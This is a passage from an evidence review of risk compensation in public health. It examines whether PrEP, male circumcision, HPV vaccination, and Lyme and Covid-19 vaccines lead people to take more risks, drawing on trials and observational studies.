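Drug resistance can extend the harm from extra STIs to people who have no direct contact with PrEP users. Gonorrhoea has evolved resistance to one class of antibiotics after another, and both more infections and more treatment make the remaining drugs more likely to fail. Frequent screening, the usual remedy for extra STIs, can add to this problem by increasing antibiotic use.

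Drug-resistant HIV is a separate concern that has little to do with condoms. In PROUD, three men had undetected HIV when they started PrEP or caught it around that time. In two of them the virus developed resistance mutations, probably because of the emtricitabine. The two men infected later, who were apparently not taking their pills, had no resistance. Careful HIV testing before the first prescription would reduce this risk more directly than persuading men on PrEP to use condoms.

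The argument about benefits is strong when applied to the user's own choice, so a fall in condom use should not by itself count as a harm. The extra STIs should count, especially those passed on to other people. For men at high risk who take PrEP reliably, these infections are a modest harm compared with the HIV infections prevented. The case for PrEP is weaker for men who would otherwise use condoms every time, particularly if they often miss their pills.

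## Male circumcision trials in Africa

Circumcision is permanent, whereas PrEP protects a man only while he keeps taking the pills. But in trials in South Africa, Kenya and Uganda, circumcision cut men's risk of catching HIV by only 50 to 60%. It would take a much smaller increase in risky sex to cancel out that protection than to cancel out the protection of a drug that is 92% effective.

Exposure would have to rise by 150% to cancel a 60% cut in risk, and by 104% to cancel a 51% cut, according to the break-even formula. Few populations are likely to change that much on average, but some individuals could. A man whose risk rises fivefold when he gives up condoms, as in the PrEP example, would end up at twice his original risk even with a 60% reduction from circumcision.

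Like PROUD, these trials were randomised, and the men knew which group they were in. Differences in sexual behaviour between the groups therefore estimate risk compensation directly, and the HIV results already include its effect.

### Sexual behaviour in the three trials

*Randomized, Controlled Intervention Trial of Male Circumcision for Reduction of HIV Infection* (Auvert, Taljaard and colleagues, 2005) reported the first trial, in Orange Farm, near Johannesburg. The trial enrolled 3,274 men aged 18 to 24. Half were offered circumcision within a week, and the rest were asked to wait until the trial ended. It stopped early because far fewer men had caught HIV in the circumcision group (20) than in the control group (49).

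*Risk Compensation Is Not Associated with Male Circumcision in Kisumu, Kenya* (Mattson, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) summarises the behavioural results of all three trials.

| Trial | Men | Fall in HIV infections | Riskier behaviour among circumcised men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orange Farm, South Africa | 3,274 | 60% | More sexual contacts: 5.9 v 5.0 in months 4–12, 7.5 v 6.4 in months 13–21 |
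| Kisumu, Kenya | 2,784 | 53% | More condomless sex at 24 months: 51% v 46% of men |
| Rakai, Uganda | 4,996 | 51–60% | More inconsistent condom use at 6 months only |

The Orange Farm result is the clearest sign of compensation. Auvert and colleagues set a stricter threshold for significance because they tested several behaviours, and the circumcised group still had significantly more sexual contacts in both periods. Most of the other measures they reported were also slightly higher in that group, but not significantly.

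If 17% more contacts meant 17% more exposure to HIV, circumcision's direct effect would have been about 66% protection, and compensation would have offset about 9% of it. The true offset was probably smaller, because more sex with the same partner adds less risk than sex with new partners. Auvert and colleagues also found that adjusting for reported behaviour raised the estimated protection only from 60% to 61%, though adjustment cannot fully correct for behaviour that men misreport.

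In Kisumu both groups took fewer risks than before the trial, but the control group reduced its risks more. The figures for condomless sex in *Now that you are circumcised, you cannot have first sex* are for men who had any in the previous six months, so they do not show how often it happened. Circumcised men were also less likely to report using condoms every time.

The Rakai results show little sign of risk compensation. At six months, circumcised men were more likely to use condoms inconsistently, but uncircumcised men were more likely never to use them. Condom use and numbers of partners were similar in both groups at 12 and 24 months, and uncircumcised men were more likely to drink alcohol with sex.

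### Testing for infections in Kisumu

The main trials included only a few questions about sex, so Mattson and colleagues interviewed 1,319 of the Kisumu participants about each partner from the previous six months, up to 12. They combined 18 behaviours into a risk score and found almost no difference between the groups over the next year. Among men who were having sex, circumcised men's scores were 1% higher after adjustment, with a range from 2% lower to 3% higher.

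The men also had laboratory tests for gonorrhoea, chlamydia and trichomoniasis. At six months, 6% of circumcised men and 3% of the others had a new infection. At 12 months the figures were 2% and 3%. The six-month gap may partly reflect a chance difference between the groups. At the start, 10% of the circumcision group had an infection, compared with 7% of the controls, and untreated partners could have reinfected some of these men.

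Over the whole year, circumcised men had 1.25 times the odds of a new infection, with a range from 0.79 to 2.00. Because these infections were rare, the upper limit corresponds to roughly twice as many infections. A doubling of exposure would cancel two-thirds of a 60% protective effect. Complete compensation is therefore unlikely, but the tests are much too imprecise to rule out a substantial amount. Circumcision may also protect men against trichomoniasis itself, which could hide some extra risk-taking.

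### Counselling and uncertain protection

Orange Farm participants received 15 to 20 minutes of counselling at each visit, along with free condoms. In Kisumu, staff tested and counselled men at 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. The circumcised and control groups received the same help, so counselling alone could not create a difference in behaviour between them. But it could have reduced a difference by persuading circumcised men to keep using condoms when they would otherwise have stopped.

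The trials had another weakness as tests of compensation. Men knew they were circumcised, but circumcision had not yet been shown to protect against HIV. Auvert and colleagues told participants that its effect on HIV was unknown, and the Kisumu researchers described the evidence as inconclusive. Even so, 57% of the circumcision group in Kisumu thought at the start that circumcision reduced the risk of HIV, and 75% thought so a year later. The proportions in the control group were nearly identical.

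Longer follow-up helps with both problems, because by then the men knew the trial results. *Impact of male circumcision on risk of HIV infection in men*, a 2020 review, covers the years after the trials in Kenya and Uganda closed, when the control groups could have the operation too. Among the 1,545 men who stayed in the Kenyan study, those who were circumcised were 58% less likely to catch HIV, with no sign that their protection faded over six years. In Rakai, Uganda, the reduction was 73% in the three and a half years after the trial, and circumcised and uncircumcised men did not differ in sexual behaviour.

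By this stage men were choosing circumcision for themselves, and in Kenya those at lower risk were more likely to choose it. The researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, but some selection bias could remain. The Kenyan estimate is also much less precise than the Rakai one. If circumcision directly reduces HIV risk by 60%, the least favourable end of the Kenyan range is consistent with a 65% rise in exposure, compared with about 12.5% for Rakai.

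### Telling men in Malawi about the trials

Circumcision changes a man's body as well as his beliefs about risk. To isolate the effect of beliefs, Godlonton, Munthali and Thornton (2014), in *Responding to Risk*, randomised information about circumcision rather than the procedure itself. In 2008 they interviewed men aged 25 to 40 in rural Malawi, most of whom had been traditionally circumcised as boys. In half of the villages, interviewers then spent about ten minutes explaining the three trials and why circumcision partly protects men against HIV.

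Circumcised men who hear that circumcision lowers the risk of HIV infection learn that they are safer than they thought, while uncircumcised men learn that they are at higher risk than circumcised men. If perceived risk drives behaviour, circumcised men should then take more risks and uncircumcised men fewer.

A year later, only the uncircumcised men had changed their sexual behavior. Compared with uncircumcised men in the other villages, they reported about two fewer sex acts in the past month, or roughly a quarter fewer, and used about one more condom. They also scored 0.18 standard deviations lower on an index of risky sex. Among circumcised men, who made up about 900 of the 1,228 men in the analysis, the index was 0.008 standard deviations higher, practically zero. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.10 standard deviations.

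This is fairly strong evidence that telling circumcised men about their protection does not lead them to take much more sexual risk, although two features of the experiment limit that evidence.

First, the information did not create a large difference in beliefs. The share of men in the comparison villages who knew that circumcision lowers the risk of HIV rose from 35% to 61% during the year, perhaps because of news coverage. Many men also thought HIV was far more infectious than it is. The typical man expected 100 out of 100 men to catch it from a single unprotected act with an infected woman, when the true figure is below one. Even if learning about circumcision lowered his estimate to 90, he would still have a strong reason to be careful.

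Second, most of the behaviour was self-reported, and men who had discussed HIV prevention with an interviewer might later have felt more pressure to report safe sex. That could exaggerate the improvement among uncircumcised men and hide a small increase in risk among circumcised men. When interviewers offered condoms for sale at the end, the men who had received the information were not significantly more likely to buy them.

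The Malawi result suggests another explanation for the gap in condomless sex in Kisumu. By the end of the first year, three-quarters of the Kisumu control group believed that circumcision was protective, and some of them may have become more careful because they knew they lacked that protection. If so, comparing the groups would overstate how much circumcision itself increased risk-taking.

### Is sex like driving?

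Wilson, Xiong and Mattson (2014), in *Is sex like driving?*, reanalysed the Kisumu data and divided the men by whether they believed circumcision protects against HIV. Believing that their risk had fallen seemed to make men more careful, while a competing effect that did not depend on belief made them less careful. Risk compensation predicts the opposite, that believers would become less careful, because only they think they are safer.

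*The Behavioral Response to Male Circumcision* (Xiong, 2011), an earlier thesis on the same data, gives the size of these effects. In the first six months, circumcision raised the share of non-believers with more than one partner by 8.6 percentage points. The effect was 12 points lower for believers, which implies a fall of about 3 points. Since 57% of the men were believers, the two effects would combine to an overall rise of just under 2 points. That matches the small difference that Mattson and colleagues found, with 39% of circumcised men and 38% of the others reporting more than one partner.

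Wilson and colleagues propose that circumcision made men who believed it protects against HIV less fatalistic. Suppose a man thinks that each unprotected act with an infected partner carries a 50% chance of infection. After nine such acts he is almost certain that he has HIV, so a tenth would add only 0.1 percentage points to his perceived risk. If he thinks circumcision has cut the chance to 20% per act, the tenth would add 2.7 points. His perceived total risk is lower, but another act adds more to it, so he has more reason to be careful.

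When men judge the risk accurately, the effect runs the other way. If the chance of infection per act is 0.1%, a man is almost certainly still uninfected after ten acts, and circumcision reduces the added risk of the tenth from about 0.1 percentage points to 0.04. Peltzman's reasoning then applies, because the lower risk gives him less reason to avoid risky sex. Correcting exaggerated fears about HIV could therefore, in principle, reduce risky sex among some men, although the model does not estimate how many people are fatalistic enough for this to happen.

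The explanation is clever, but the evidence for it is weak. Only the operation was assigned at random, and *The skin I live in*, a post on the development blog Aid Thoughts, objected that belief might stand in for something else, such as general knowledge about health. Xiong found that age, education and similar characteristics could not account for the pattern, but the data had no direct measure of health knowledge. The Malawi men were also as pessimistic as the fatalism model requires, yet the circumcised ones did not become more careful when they heard the news.

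It is even harder to explain why non-believers took more risks. Xiong suggests that women might prefer circumcised partners, or that having fewer other infections might increase men's interest in sex. Aid Thoughts doubted the first idea because a woman usually finds out late that a man is circumcised. The result could also be due to chance, since splitting a sample with no overall effect can easily produce two subgroups that appear to move in opposite directions. Circumcised believers also seemed to use condoms less often in the second six months, which does not fit the simple account.

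Neither study found that believing that circumcision protects against HIV led circumcised men to take more risks overall. The Malawi experiment deserves more weight because it randomised who received the information, whereas Wilson and colleagues relied on the beliefs men already held.

### National programmes

The World Health Organization recommended circumcision for HIV prevention in 2007, and national programmes then offered it to millions of men who received less counselling than trial participants. *Does risk compensation behaviour neutralize the benefits of voluntary medical male circumcision?* (BMJ, 2014) describes a study in Kenya's Nyanza Province that followed about 1,600 men who chose the operation and a similar number who did not. Over two years the researchers found no risk compensation, and condom use rose. These men already knew that circumcision worked. But because they chose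 for themselves, men who were becoming more careful anyway may have been more likely to have the operation.

National surveys are not limited to volunteers, but the makeup of the circumcised group changes as more men get circumcised. Shi, Li and Dushoff (2017), in *Evidence that promotion of male circumcision did not lead to sexual risk*, compared circumcised and uncircumcised men in ten African countries before and after the campaigns began and found no sign of risk compensation.

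Ugandan survey data were less reassuring. *A comparison of sexual risk behaviours and HIV seroprevalence* found that between the 2004 and 2011 surveys, condom use with non-marital partners fell among circumcised men but not among uncircumcised men. Other risky behaviours did not change significantly. Giving up condoms is the most dangerous form of compensation here, because condoms protect better than circumcision does.

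Evidence published since 2020 still leans against risk compensation. *Understanding the Evolving Role of Voluntary Medical Male Circumcision*, a 2022 review, cites a pooled analysis of trials and cohort studies that found no compensation for at least two years after the operation. Of the other recent studies it covers, several found none, four reported possible compensation, and one found that men had more partners but used condoms more.

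Men with traditional circumcisions may be at more risk than these studies imply. According to *Learning That Circumcision Is Protective against HIV*, traditional surgeons sometimes leave part of the foreskin, which reduces the protection, and they do not usually provide counselling. A man with a partial circumcision and no counselling could take more sexual risks because he believes his chance of catching HIV has fallen by 60%, when it has fallen by less.

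### Risk to female partners

Circumcision does not appear to protect a woman directly if her partner has HIV. Xiong cites a Ugandan trial in which circumcising infected men did not reduce transmission to their partners over two years. Pooling that trial with six other analyses gave an estimate of 20% lower risk for women, but the range was from 47% lower to 36% higher.

Women benefit indirectly because fewer men catch the virus. That benefit takes years to build up, whereas a man who stops using condoms can endanger his partner immediately. If a programme eventually reduced the share of men with HIV by 30%, exposure would have to rise by 43% to cancel the benefit to women. Until that share starts to fall, any increase in exposure makes women less safe.

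*Male Circumcision for HIV Prevention in High HIV Prevalence Settings*, a 2009 expert group report, compared mathematical models of the whole epidemic. In these models, risk compensation by circumcised men and their partners had little effect on total infections. But if compensation was extreme, individual women who assumed that a circumcised partner was free of HIV could face more risk even while infections fell overall. The benefit to both sexes shrank substantially if uncircumcised men also took more risks, as some men not on PrEP may have done in Australia.

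Women's beliefs therefore matter as well as men's. FHI 360 (2024) reports that in a Kenyan study, 84% of women whose partners had recently been circumcised thought they had little or no chance of catching HIV. Of these women, 38% gave the circumcision as a reason. Women were also more likely than men to agree, for example, that condoms were now less necessary. These findings concern opinions rather than behaviour, and some of the women may have been right that their risk was low if their partners did not have HIV.

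The Malawi information campaign unintentionally encouraged a similar belief. According to J-PAL's *Circumcision, Information, and HIV Prevention in Malawi*, men who heard that circumcision protects men were more likely to think that it protects women too, and their wives shared the mistake. In another Malawian study, *Perceived HIV-protective benefits of male circumcision*, about 90% of the women surveyed knew that a woman could still catch HIV from a circumcised man, but several women in longer interviews thought that circumcision gave a woman some protection even if the man was infected. J-PAL recommends that campaigns say explicitly that circumcision has no proven benefit for a man's partner, without discouraging men from having it.

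## HPV vaccination and adolescent sexual behaviour

Human papillomavirus (HPV) is a group of viruses, many of which pass between people during sex. Most infections clear up without treatment, but a persistent infection with certain types can lead to cervical cancer years later. The first vaccine reached the market in 2006. It prevents new infections but does little against existing ones, so most programmes offer it in early adolescence, before girls start having sex. Men who take PrEP are usually sexually active already, but critics of the HPV vaccine feared that it would lead children to start having sex.

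### The case for worrying

Part of the fear about HPV vaccination is that it will lead to ordinary risk compensation. A girl who learns that the vaccine has removed one danger of sex has slightly less reason to avoid sex. She may also wrongly believe that the vaccine protects her against every STI, and see less need for condoms.

The other part is that vaccination may suggest permission. If adults arrange for a 12-year-old girl to be vaccinated against a sexually transmitted virus, she may infer that they expect her to have sex soon and do not much mind. Kasting, Shapiro and colleagues (2016), in *Tempest in a teapot*, quote Roman Catholic bishops in Canada who wrote that vaccination in schools "sends a message that early sexual intercourse is allowed". Such a message could influence a girl who knows nothing about HPV, and even classmates who were not vaccinated.

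The HPV vaccine is highly effective, but it has no direct effect on pregnancy, chlamydia or HIV, so any extra unprotected sex after vaccination would raise those risks in full. They also begin in a girl's teens, while the cancer she avoids would probably have come much later. Because programmes vaccinate whole school years, even a small average change in behaviour could lead to many more pregnancies.

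In the surveys that Kasting and colleagues cite, between 16% and 26% of parents worried that vaccination would make their child's sexual behaviour riskier, but only 3 to 6% gave this as a reason for refusing the vaccine. Smith, Kaufman and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccination on clinical indicators of sexual behaviour*, call such fears a major determinant of refusal, but these figures suggest a smaller role.

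A worried parent might delay a daughter's vaccination rather than refuse it, but the vaccine protects less when given later. In a 2025 review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, *Effects of human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccination programmes on community rates*, Henschke, Bergman and colleagues found 80% less cervical cancer among women vaccinated by the age of 16, compared with 63% less across all ages at vaccination.

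### Comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated women

Kasting and colleagues reviewed 20 studies published between 2011 and 2015, with 521,879 female participants. They concluded that none found riskier sexual behaviour or more STIs as a result of vaccination. Several found less risky behaviour or fewer STIs among vaccinated participants. In one study, vaccinated participants had half the odds of reporting vaginal sex without a condom (odds ratio 0.5, 95% interval 0.4 to 0.6). In a Nordic survey, women vaccinated through an organised programme before first having sex had about a quarter of the odds of using no contraception that first time (0.27, 0.15 to 0.48). In a British study, unvaccinated women had 2.3 times the odds of a positive chlamydia test (1.06 to 5.00).

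Selection is a better explanation than vaccination for why the vaccinated group was so much more careful. A conversation with the nurse might help a little, but an injection is unlikely to change behaviour this much. Families who accept one kind of preventive care tend to accept others, and their daughters probably differ in many ways from girls whose families decline. The same British study found that unvaccinated women were more likely to smoke, a difference that HPV vaccination is very unlikely to have caused.

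Selection can also work in the other direction. Some women ask for the vaccine because they have started having sex, and doctors recommend it more strongly to patients they believe are sexually active. A Swedish study found that vaccinated schoolgirls were more likely to have had a one-night stand, but 62% of the girls had had sex before they were vaccinated, so the one-night stands may well have come before the vaccine.

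Selection bias can hide risk compensation as well as create a false appearance of it, so twenty reassuring studies are much weaker evidence than they seem. The total number of participants adds little reassurance, since about 90% of them come from two studies, one in Ontario and one using American insurance records. Those two dealt with selection far better than the rest.

A smaller English study also avoided comparing girls who chose vaccination with girls who did not. It surveyed 433 girls aged 16 and 17 at four schools that had offered the vaccine and 620 at three schools that had not. In the first group 41.2% were sexually active, compared with 41.6% in the second. The schools could differ in other ways, and the 95% interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.7 to 1.4. At the upper end, being offered the vaccine would have raised the share from about 42% to 50%, a large effect.

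### Ontario's birth-date cut-off

In September 2007 Ontario began offering the HPV vaccine free to girls in grade 8, when most are 13. Girls born in 1994 or later were eligible. Those born earlier had generally just missed the programme and would have had to pay about $400 for the three doses.

Smith and colleagues treated this eligibility cut-off as a natural experiment. They used provincial health records to follow 260,493 girls born between 1992 and 1995 until March of grade 12. About 51% of the eligible girls received all three doses in grades 8 and 9, compared with under 1% of the ineligible girls.

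The researchers counted pregnancies and STIs other than HPV from the start of grade 10. In that period 10,187 of the girls had a recorded pregnancy and 6,259 had an STI. The table gives relative risks with 95% intervals, where 1 means no change.

| Outcome | Effect of having the vaccine | Effect of being eligible for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pregnancy | 0.99 (0.79–1.23) | 1.00 (0.92–1.09) |
| Other STIs | 0.81 (0.62–1.05) | 0.92 (0.83–1.03) |
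| Either | 0.96 (0.81–1.14) | 0.99 (0.93–1.06) |

The vaccine prevents most genital warts, and doctors probably recorded some cases of warts under "other venereal diseases". Vaccination could therefore have lowered the STI figure without making girls more cautious. For this reason, Smith and colleagues trust the pregnancy figures more. The vaccine does not prevent pregnancy, just as PrEP does not prevent syphilis, so each outcome is a better indicator of changes in sexual behaviour.

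At the upper end of the interval, vaccination would raise the risk of pregnancy by 23%, or about 9 extra pregnancies per 1,000 vaccinated girls. The study cannot exclude an effect of that size, which would matter a great deal to the girls concerned but would only slightly reduce the protection against cancer. If a vaccine cut cervical cancer by 80%, a 23% rise in exposure to HPV would offset only about 6% of the benefit. Exposure would have to rise fivefold to cancel the benefit entirely.

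The estimates for eligibility are the better test of the permission argument, because they cover every girl in the school years that the programme reached, including those who declined the vaccine. Their upper limit for an increase in pregnancy is only 9%. A message that reached all of Ontario's teenagers, such as a news story, would have affected the older girls too, so this comparison would not detect its effect.

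Ideally, the researchers would compare girls born in the last weeks of 1993 with girls born in the first weeks of 1994. But in Ontario, girls born in January are among the oldest in their grade and girls born in December are among the youngest, so the January girls are almost a year older when both groups are followed through the same grades. Girls born early in the year also had more pregnancies and STIs in every birth year. Smith and colleagues adjusted for this by comparing girls born at the same time of year. The comparison is therefore between girls born about a year apart, and it is only reliable if the researchers adjusted correctly for the trend from year to year.

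The share of girls with a recorded pregnancy fell with each birth cohort, from 4.3% for those born in 1992 to 4.1% for 1993, 3.8% for 1994 and 3.4% for 1995. Eligibility for vaccination began with the 1994 cohort. If vaccination had encouraged sex, the decline should have slowed or reversed between 1993 and 1994, but it continued smoothly. This makes a large effect on pregnancy unlikely, even if one doubts the statistical model.

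Pregnancy counts still miss some kinds of compensation. A girl on the contraceptive pill who stopped using condoms would rarely become pregnant, but she would be at greater risk of chlamydia. The STI figures should reflect this, but they include warts, which makes them harder to interpret.

### STIs before and after vaccination in the United States

Jena and colleagues (2015), in *Incidence of sexually transmitted infections after human papillomavirus vaccination among adolescent females*, addressed selection differently. They used American insurance claims from 2005 to 2010 to follow 21,610 vaccinated girls aged 12 to 18 and 186,501 unvaccinated girls of the same ages. For each group, they compared the rates of STI diagnoses in the years before and after vaccination.

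In the year before vaccination, 4.3 per 1,000 of the vaccinated girls had an STI diagnosis, compared with 2.8 per 1,000 of the others. This difference reflects selection, in the opposite direction from the Nordic survey. According to Scientific American's *Teen HPV Vaccine Does Not Spur Riskier Sex*, under 3% of the girls had received the vaccine by the end of 2006 and just over 25% by 2010.

A year later, STI rates had risen by more than half among vaccinated girls, to 6.8 per 1,000, and by half among unvaccinated girls, to 4.2. STI rates tend to rise as teenagers grow older, so the increase among vaccinated girls alone would not show an effect of the vaccine. The ratio between the two increases was 1.05 (95% interval 0.80 to 1.38). Results were similar for girls aged 12 to 14, girls aged 15 to 18, and those using contraceptives.

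An increase of more than a third is therefore still possible. The result also depends a little on whether the change in each group's rate is measured as a ratio or a difference. The rate rose by about 2.5 per 1,000 among vaccinated girls and by 1.4 among the others. The excess of about 1 per 1,000 amounts to some 23 girls, which could easily be chance. Ratios are the natural choice if growing older multiplies every girl's risk by the same factor, but nobody knows whether it does.

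The insurance claims are limited evidence about behaviour. They record diagnoses, so a girl who sees doctors more often may have more infections found. One year is also a short time for a 12-year-old's sexual behaviour to change. The Ontario records run for more than four years after girls entered grade 8, so they are much better suited to testing what parents feared.

Both studies improve greatly on the usual method. Smith and colleagues criticise an earlier American study by Robert Bednarczyk and colleagues, which researchers often cite as showing that vaccination has no effect. That study compared 1,398 vaccinated and unvaccinated girls and estimated 29% more pregnancies, STIs and related outcomes among the vaccinated. The range ran from 8% fewer to 80% more, so the study does not rule out a large increase.

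### State laws and repeated surveys

Several American states passed laws to encourage HPV vaccination, for example by paying for the vaccine or teaching pupils about it. A study published by the American Academy of Pediatrics (2018) found that sexual activity among teenagers did not increase after these laws. It used survey answers from 886,981 students between 2001 and 2015 to compare changes in 16 states that had such laws with changes in 25 that did not.

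Despite its enormous sample, this study is a weak test of the vaccine because the laws hardly changed who got vaccinated. 2 Minute Medicine's *State legislation linked to increase in HPV vaccination in teenage girls* describes research by Jennifer Moss and colleagues, in which the estimated effect of HPV-specific policies on coverage ranged from a fall of 6 percentage points to a rise of 7. Suppose a law raised coverage by 7 points, and vaccination made a girl 10 points more likely to have sex, which would be a huge effect. The share of all girls having sex would then rise by only 0.7 points, which ordinary differences between states could hide.

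The study is better evidence on whether promoting the vaccine gives teenagers a sense of permission to have sex. A law that promotes the vaccine, and the public debate before it, might signal approval of teenage sex to every student in the state, vaccinated or not. If so, the effect was too small to show up in the behaviour students reported.

Gina Ogilvie and colleagues compared surveys of schoolgirls in British Columbia from 2003, 2008 and 2013. The province began vaccinating girls at school in 2008. Over the decade, the share of girls who had ever had sex fell, and sexually active girls became more likely to use condoms and other contraception. This rules out the crude prediction that mass vaccination would bring a surge in teenage sex. But the surveys had no comparison group, so they cannot show whether girls would have become even more cautious without the vaccine.

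Similar comparisons elsewhere show young women starting to have sex earlier. *Human papillomavirus (HPV) in young women in Britain* reports that the share of sexually experienced women aged 18 to 20 who had first had sex before 16 rose from 29% to 39% between two national surveys, the second in 2010 to 2012. The vaccine cannot explain much of that rise, because a woman who was 20 in 2011 was already 17 when Britain started vaccinating girls in 2008. *Direct, indirect and total effectiveness of bivalent HPV vaccine in women* reports that in Galicia, Spain, the share of young women who had first had sex by 16 rose from 37% before the vaccination programme to 58% some years into it. The two Spanish samples differed in age and in where the women were born, and habits may have been changing anyway. It would be inconsistent to accept the British Columbia trend as evidence about the vaccine but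 dismiss these two.

### Evidence since 2015

The Cochrane review by Henschke and colleagues, published in November 2025, concluded with moderate certainty that HPV vaccination probably does not increase sexual activity. The evidence came from six studies that used STIs as a measure of sexual activity, and the reviewers rated all six at serious or critical risk of bias.

More than 99% of the participants in those six studies were in the Ontario study or the insurance study, so the review adds little to what was known in 2015. It also took its Ontario figure from the STI results, which the warts had probably lowered, and left out the more trustworthy pregnancy results. Its rating of the Ontario study seems harsh, since it gives a design based on birth dates the same rating as direct comparisons of girls whose families made different choices about vaccination. Despite these problems, the review's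 conclusion is sound.

A few newer studies of individuals are less reassuring. *Changes in (risk) behavior and HPV knowledge among Dutch girls* describes a survey of 2,989 girls aged 16 and 17, with questionnaires every six months for two years. The results are roughly what risk compensation would produce. Vaccinated girls were more likely to be sexually active (odds ratio 1.19, 95% interval 1.02 to 1.39), and the gap widened slightly over time. They were also less likely to use a condom with a steady partner (0.71, 0.56 to 0.89).

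Other explanations are possible. The vaccinated girls drank more alcohol, lived in more urban areas and were much more likely to use contraceptives, and a girl on the pill has less need of a condom to avoid pregnancy. They had slightly fewer lifetime partners than the unvaccinated girls. Nearly half the participants had also dropped out by the last questionnaire. Only the widening gap is hard to explain by a fixed difference between the groups, and finding its cause would require a study with better control over selection.

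*Cervical cancer risk perceptions, sexual risk behaviors and sexually transmitted infections* reports a five-year follow-up in Uganda in which vaccinated young women had first had sex at 15.5 years on average and unvaccinated ones at 16.1. The comparison found no difference in condom use or number of partners, and it did not adjust for other ways the groups differed. Most research had ignored men before *HPV vaccination has not increased sexual activity or accelerated sexual debut* (Brouwer, Delinger and colleagues, 2019), which studied college-age men and women in Michigan and found that vaccinated people were neither more sexually active nor younger when they first had sex.

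Besides condoms, a vaccinated woman might give up cervical screening, which finds abnormal cells before they turn into cancer. She still needs screening because the vaccine does not cover every dangerous type of HPV, so skipping it would directly reduce the vaccine's benefit. Henschke and colleagues pooled two studies in which vaccinated women attended screening about 60% more often than unvaccinated women, though selection could easily account for that. Another study in the review found no difference (relative risk 0.97, 0.88 to 1.06).

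The 80% reduction in cancer among women vaccinated by 16 was measured in real populations, so it already includes the effect of any extra sex or missed screening during the years of follow-up. In Manitoba, *Incidence of anogenital warts after the introduction of the quadrivalent HPV vaccine* compared girls born just before and just after the school programme's cut-off. Among 17-year-olds, genital warts fell from 159 cases per 100,000 in the 1995 birth year to 24 in the 1998 one, though both rates are based on small numbers. Chlamydia and gonorrhoea did not fall between the two groups, so the drop in warts seems to come from the vaccine and not from girls having less sex.

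### Why girls had little reason to respond

Hedlund's four conditions for compensation are mostly missing here. A girl knows she has had an injection but may know very little about what it does, and she cannot take advantage of protection she has not heard of. Turiho, Muhwezi and colleagues (2015), in *Human Papillomavirus (HPV) Vaccination and Adolescent Girls' Knowledge and Sexuality*, surveyed schoolgirls in western Uganda and found that only 87 of 385 vaccinated girls were knowledgeable about HPV and the vaccine. Vaccinated girls did not see their sexual risk differently from unvaccinated girls.

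Manufacturers had encouraged this vagueness. *On the implications of desexualizing vaccines against sexually transmitted diseases* recounts that the companies that introduced the vaccine in the United States sold it as protection against cancer and tried to keep sex out of the discussion. A 12-year-old who thinks she has had a cancer jab has learned nothing about the dangers of sex, and she is also less likely to take the jab as permission to have sex.

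Vaccinating girls young also makes risk compensation less likely. A girl vaccinated at 12 may not face a decision about sex for years, and by then she vaguely remembers the injection as one of several she had at school. Fear of cervical cancer was also unlikely to have deterred her from having sex, because the disease is a remote danger. Pregnancy, other infections and her parents' reaction are more immediate concerns, and the vaccine removes none of them.

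If HPV accounts for a tenth of the danger that a teenage girl associates with unprotected sex, a vaccine that is 80% effective removes 8% of that danger. If she responds to the added safety as weakly as in the earlier driving example, where ε was 0.2, her exposure would rise by less than 2%. Even with ε at 1, where people trade away all the safety they gain, it would rise by about 9%. Both figures are well inside the Ontario study's margin of error for vaccinated girls.

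Girls who wrongly believe the vaccine stops all STIs might change their behaviour more, because they think it removes more of the danger. Mayhew and colleagues looked for this effect in newly vaccinated young women aged 16 to 21, according to Kasting and colleagues. Those who wrongly felt safer from other infections were *less* likely to start having sex over the next six months (odds ratio 0.13, 95% interval 0.03 to 0.69). The wide interval leaves the size of the difference uncertain. Perhaps women who gave sex little thought were also more likely to misunderstand the vaccine.

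## Covid-19 vaccines, masks and the Lyme disease vaccine

The HPV vaccine removed a danger that few teenagers were thinking about, so they had little reason to respond. People had much more reason to respond to a Covid-19 vaccine, because in 2020 and 2021 they heard about the risk daily and the precautions kept them away from friends, relatives and work. If vaccination can cause risk compensation, it should have done so then. Researchers already had one small piece of evidence from a vaccine against Lyme disease, a bacterial infection spread by tick bites.

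### Tick repellent and light-coloured clothes

For *Risk Compensation and Vaccination* (2007), Brewer, Cuite and colleagues interviewed adults by phone in parts of the north-eastern United States where Lyme disease was common. They called in spring 1999, just as the vaccine first became available, and again 18 months later. Both times they asked about five precautions, including using tick repellent, wearing light-coloured clothes and avoiding certain parts of the yard. Of the 705 people in the analysis, 42 had got the vaccine by the second interview.

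The 42 vaccinated people had felt more at risk than other people before vaccination, and felt less at risk afterwards. They also cut back more than unvaccinated people on two of the five precautions, wearing light-coloured clothes and using repellent, though the statistical evidence for repellent was weaker. But they had started out more careful than everyone else, and even after cutting back they took both precautions at least as often as unvaccinated people.

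Brewer and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of compensation. In "regression", vaccinated people drop extra precautions until they behave like the unvaccinated. In "disinhibition", they go further and take more risks than the unvaccinated. (The word here does not mean the loss of self-restraint described earlier.) They found some regression but no disinhibition, and they considered disinhibition the greater threat to public health.

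The study included only 42 vaccinated people, all early adopters, so it could easily have missed changes in the other three precautions. The vaccine might also not have caused the two drops the study found. Someone who has just pulled a tick off a child may book a vaccination and start using repellent, and will probably be using less repellent 18 months later whether or not they got the injection.

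The distinction is useful, but it does not determine whether a vaccine raises a person's risk. If someone's precautions halve their risk, giving them all up doubles their exposure. The Lyme vaccine was about 80% effective, so their risk would still fall to 0.2 × 2 = 40% of its old level. With a vaccine that was only 30% effective, their risk would rise to 140% of its old level, even if they behaved no differently from their unvaccinated neighbours.

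Regression has a limit, because people cannot give up more precautions than they were taking. The limit is probably low for Lyme disease, but it was high for Covid-19 because many people had drastically cut their social contacts and could multiply their exposure several times just by living as they had in 2019.

### Good news in Sweden

People may take fewer precautions even before they have any protection. *Anticipation of COVID-19 Vaccines Reduces Social Distancing* (Andersson, Campos-Mercade and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on 1,617 Swedes in mid-December 2020, when Britain had just begun vaccinating. One group read that some vaccines were more than 90% effective, that vaccination had started in some countries, and that the EU would probably approve a vaccine by the end of the month. They then answered questions about ten precautions, such as keeping a distance, washing hands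 and isolating when ill. The control group answered the same questions before reading the news.

The news lowered people's intentions to take ten precautions by an average of 0.19 standard deviations, with a similar drop for each. It also made people 4 percentage points less likely to agree to join a hypothetical stay-at-home programme.

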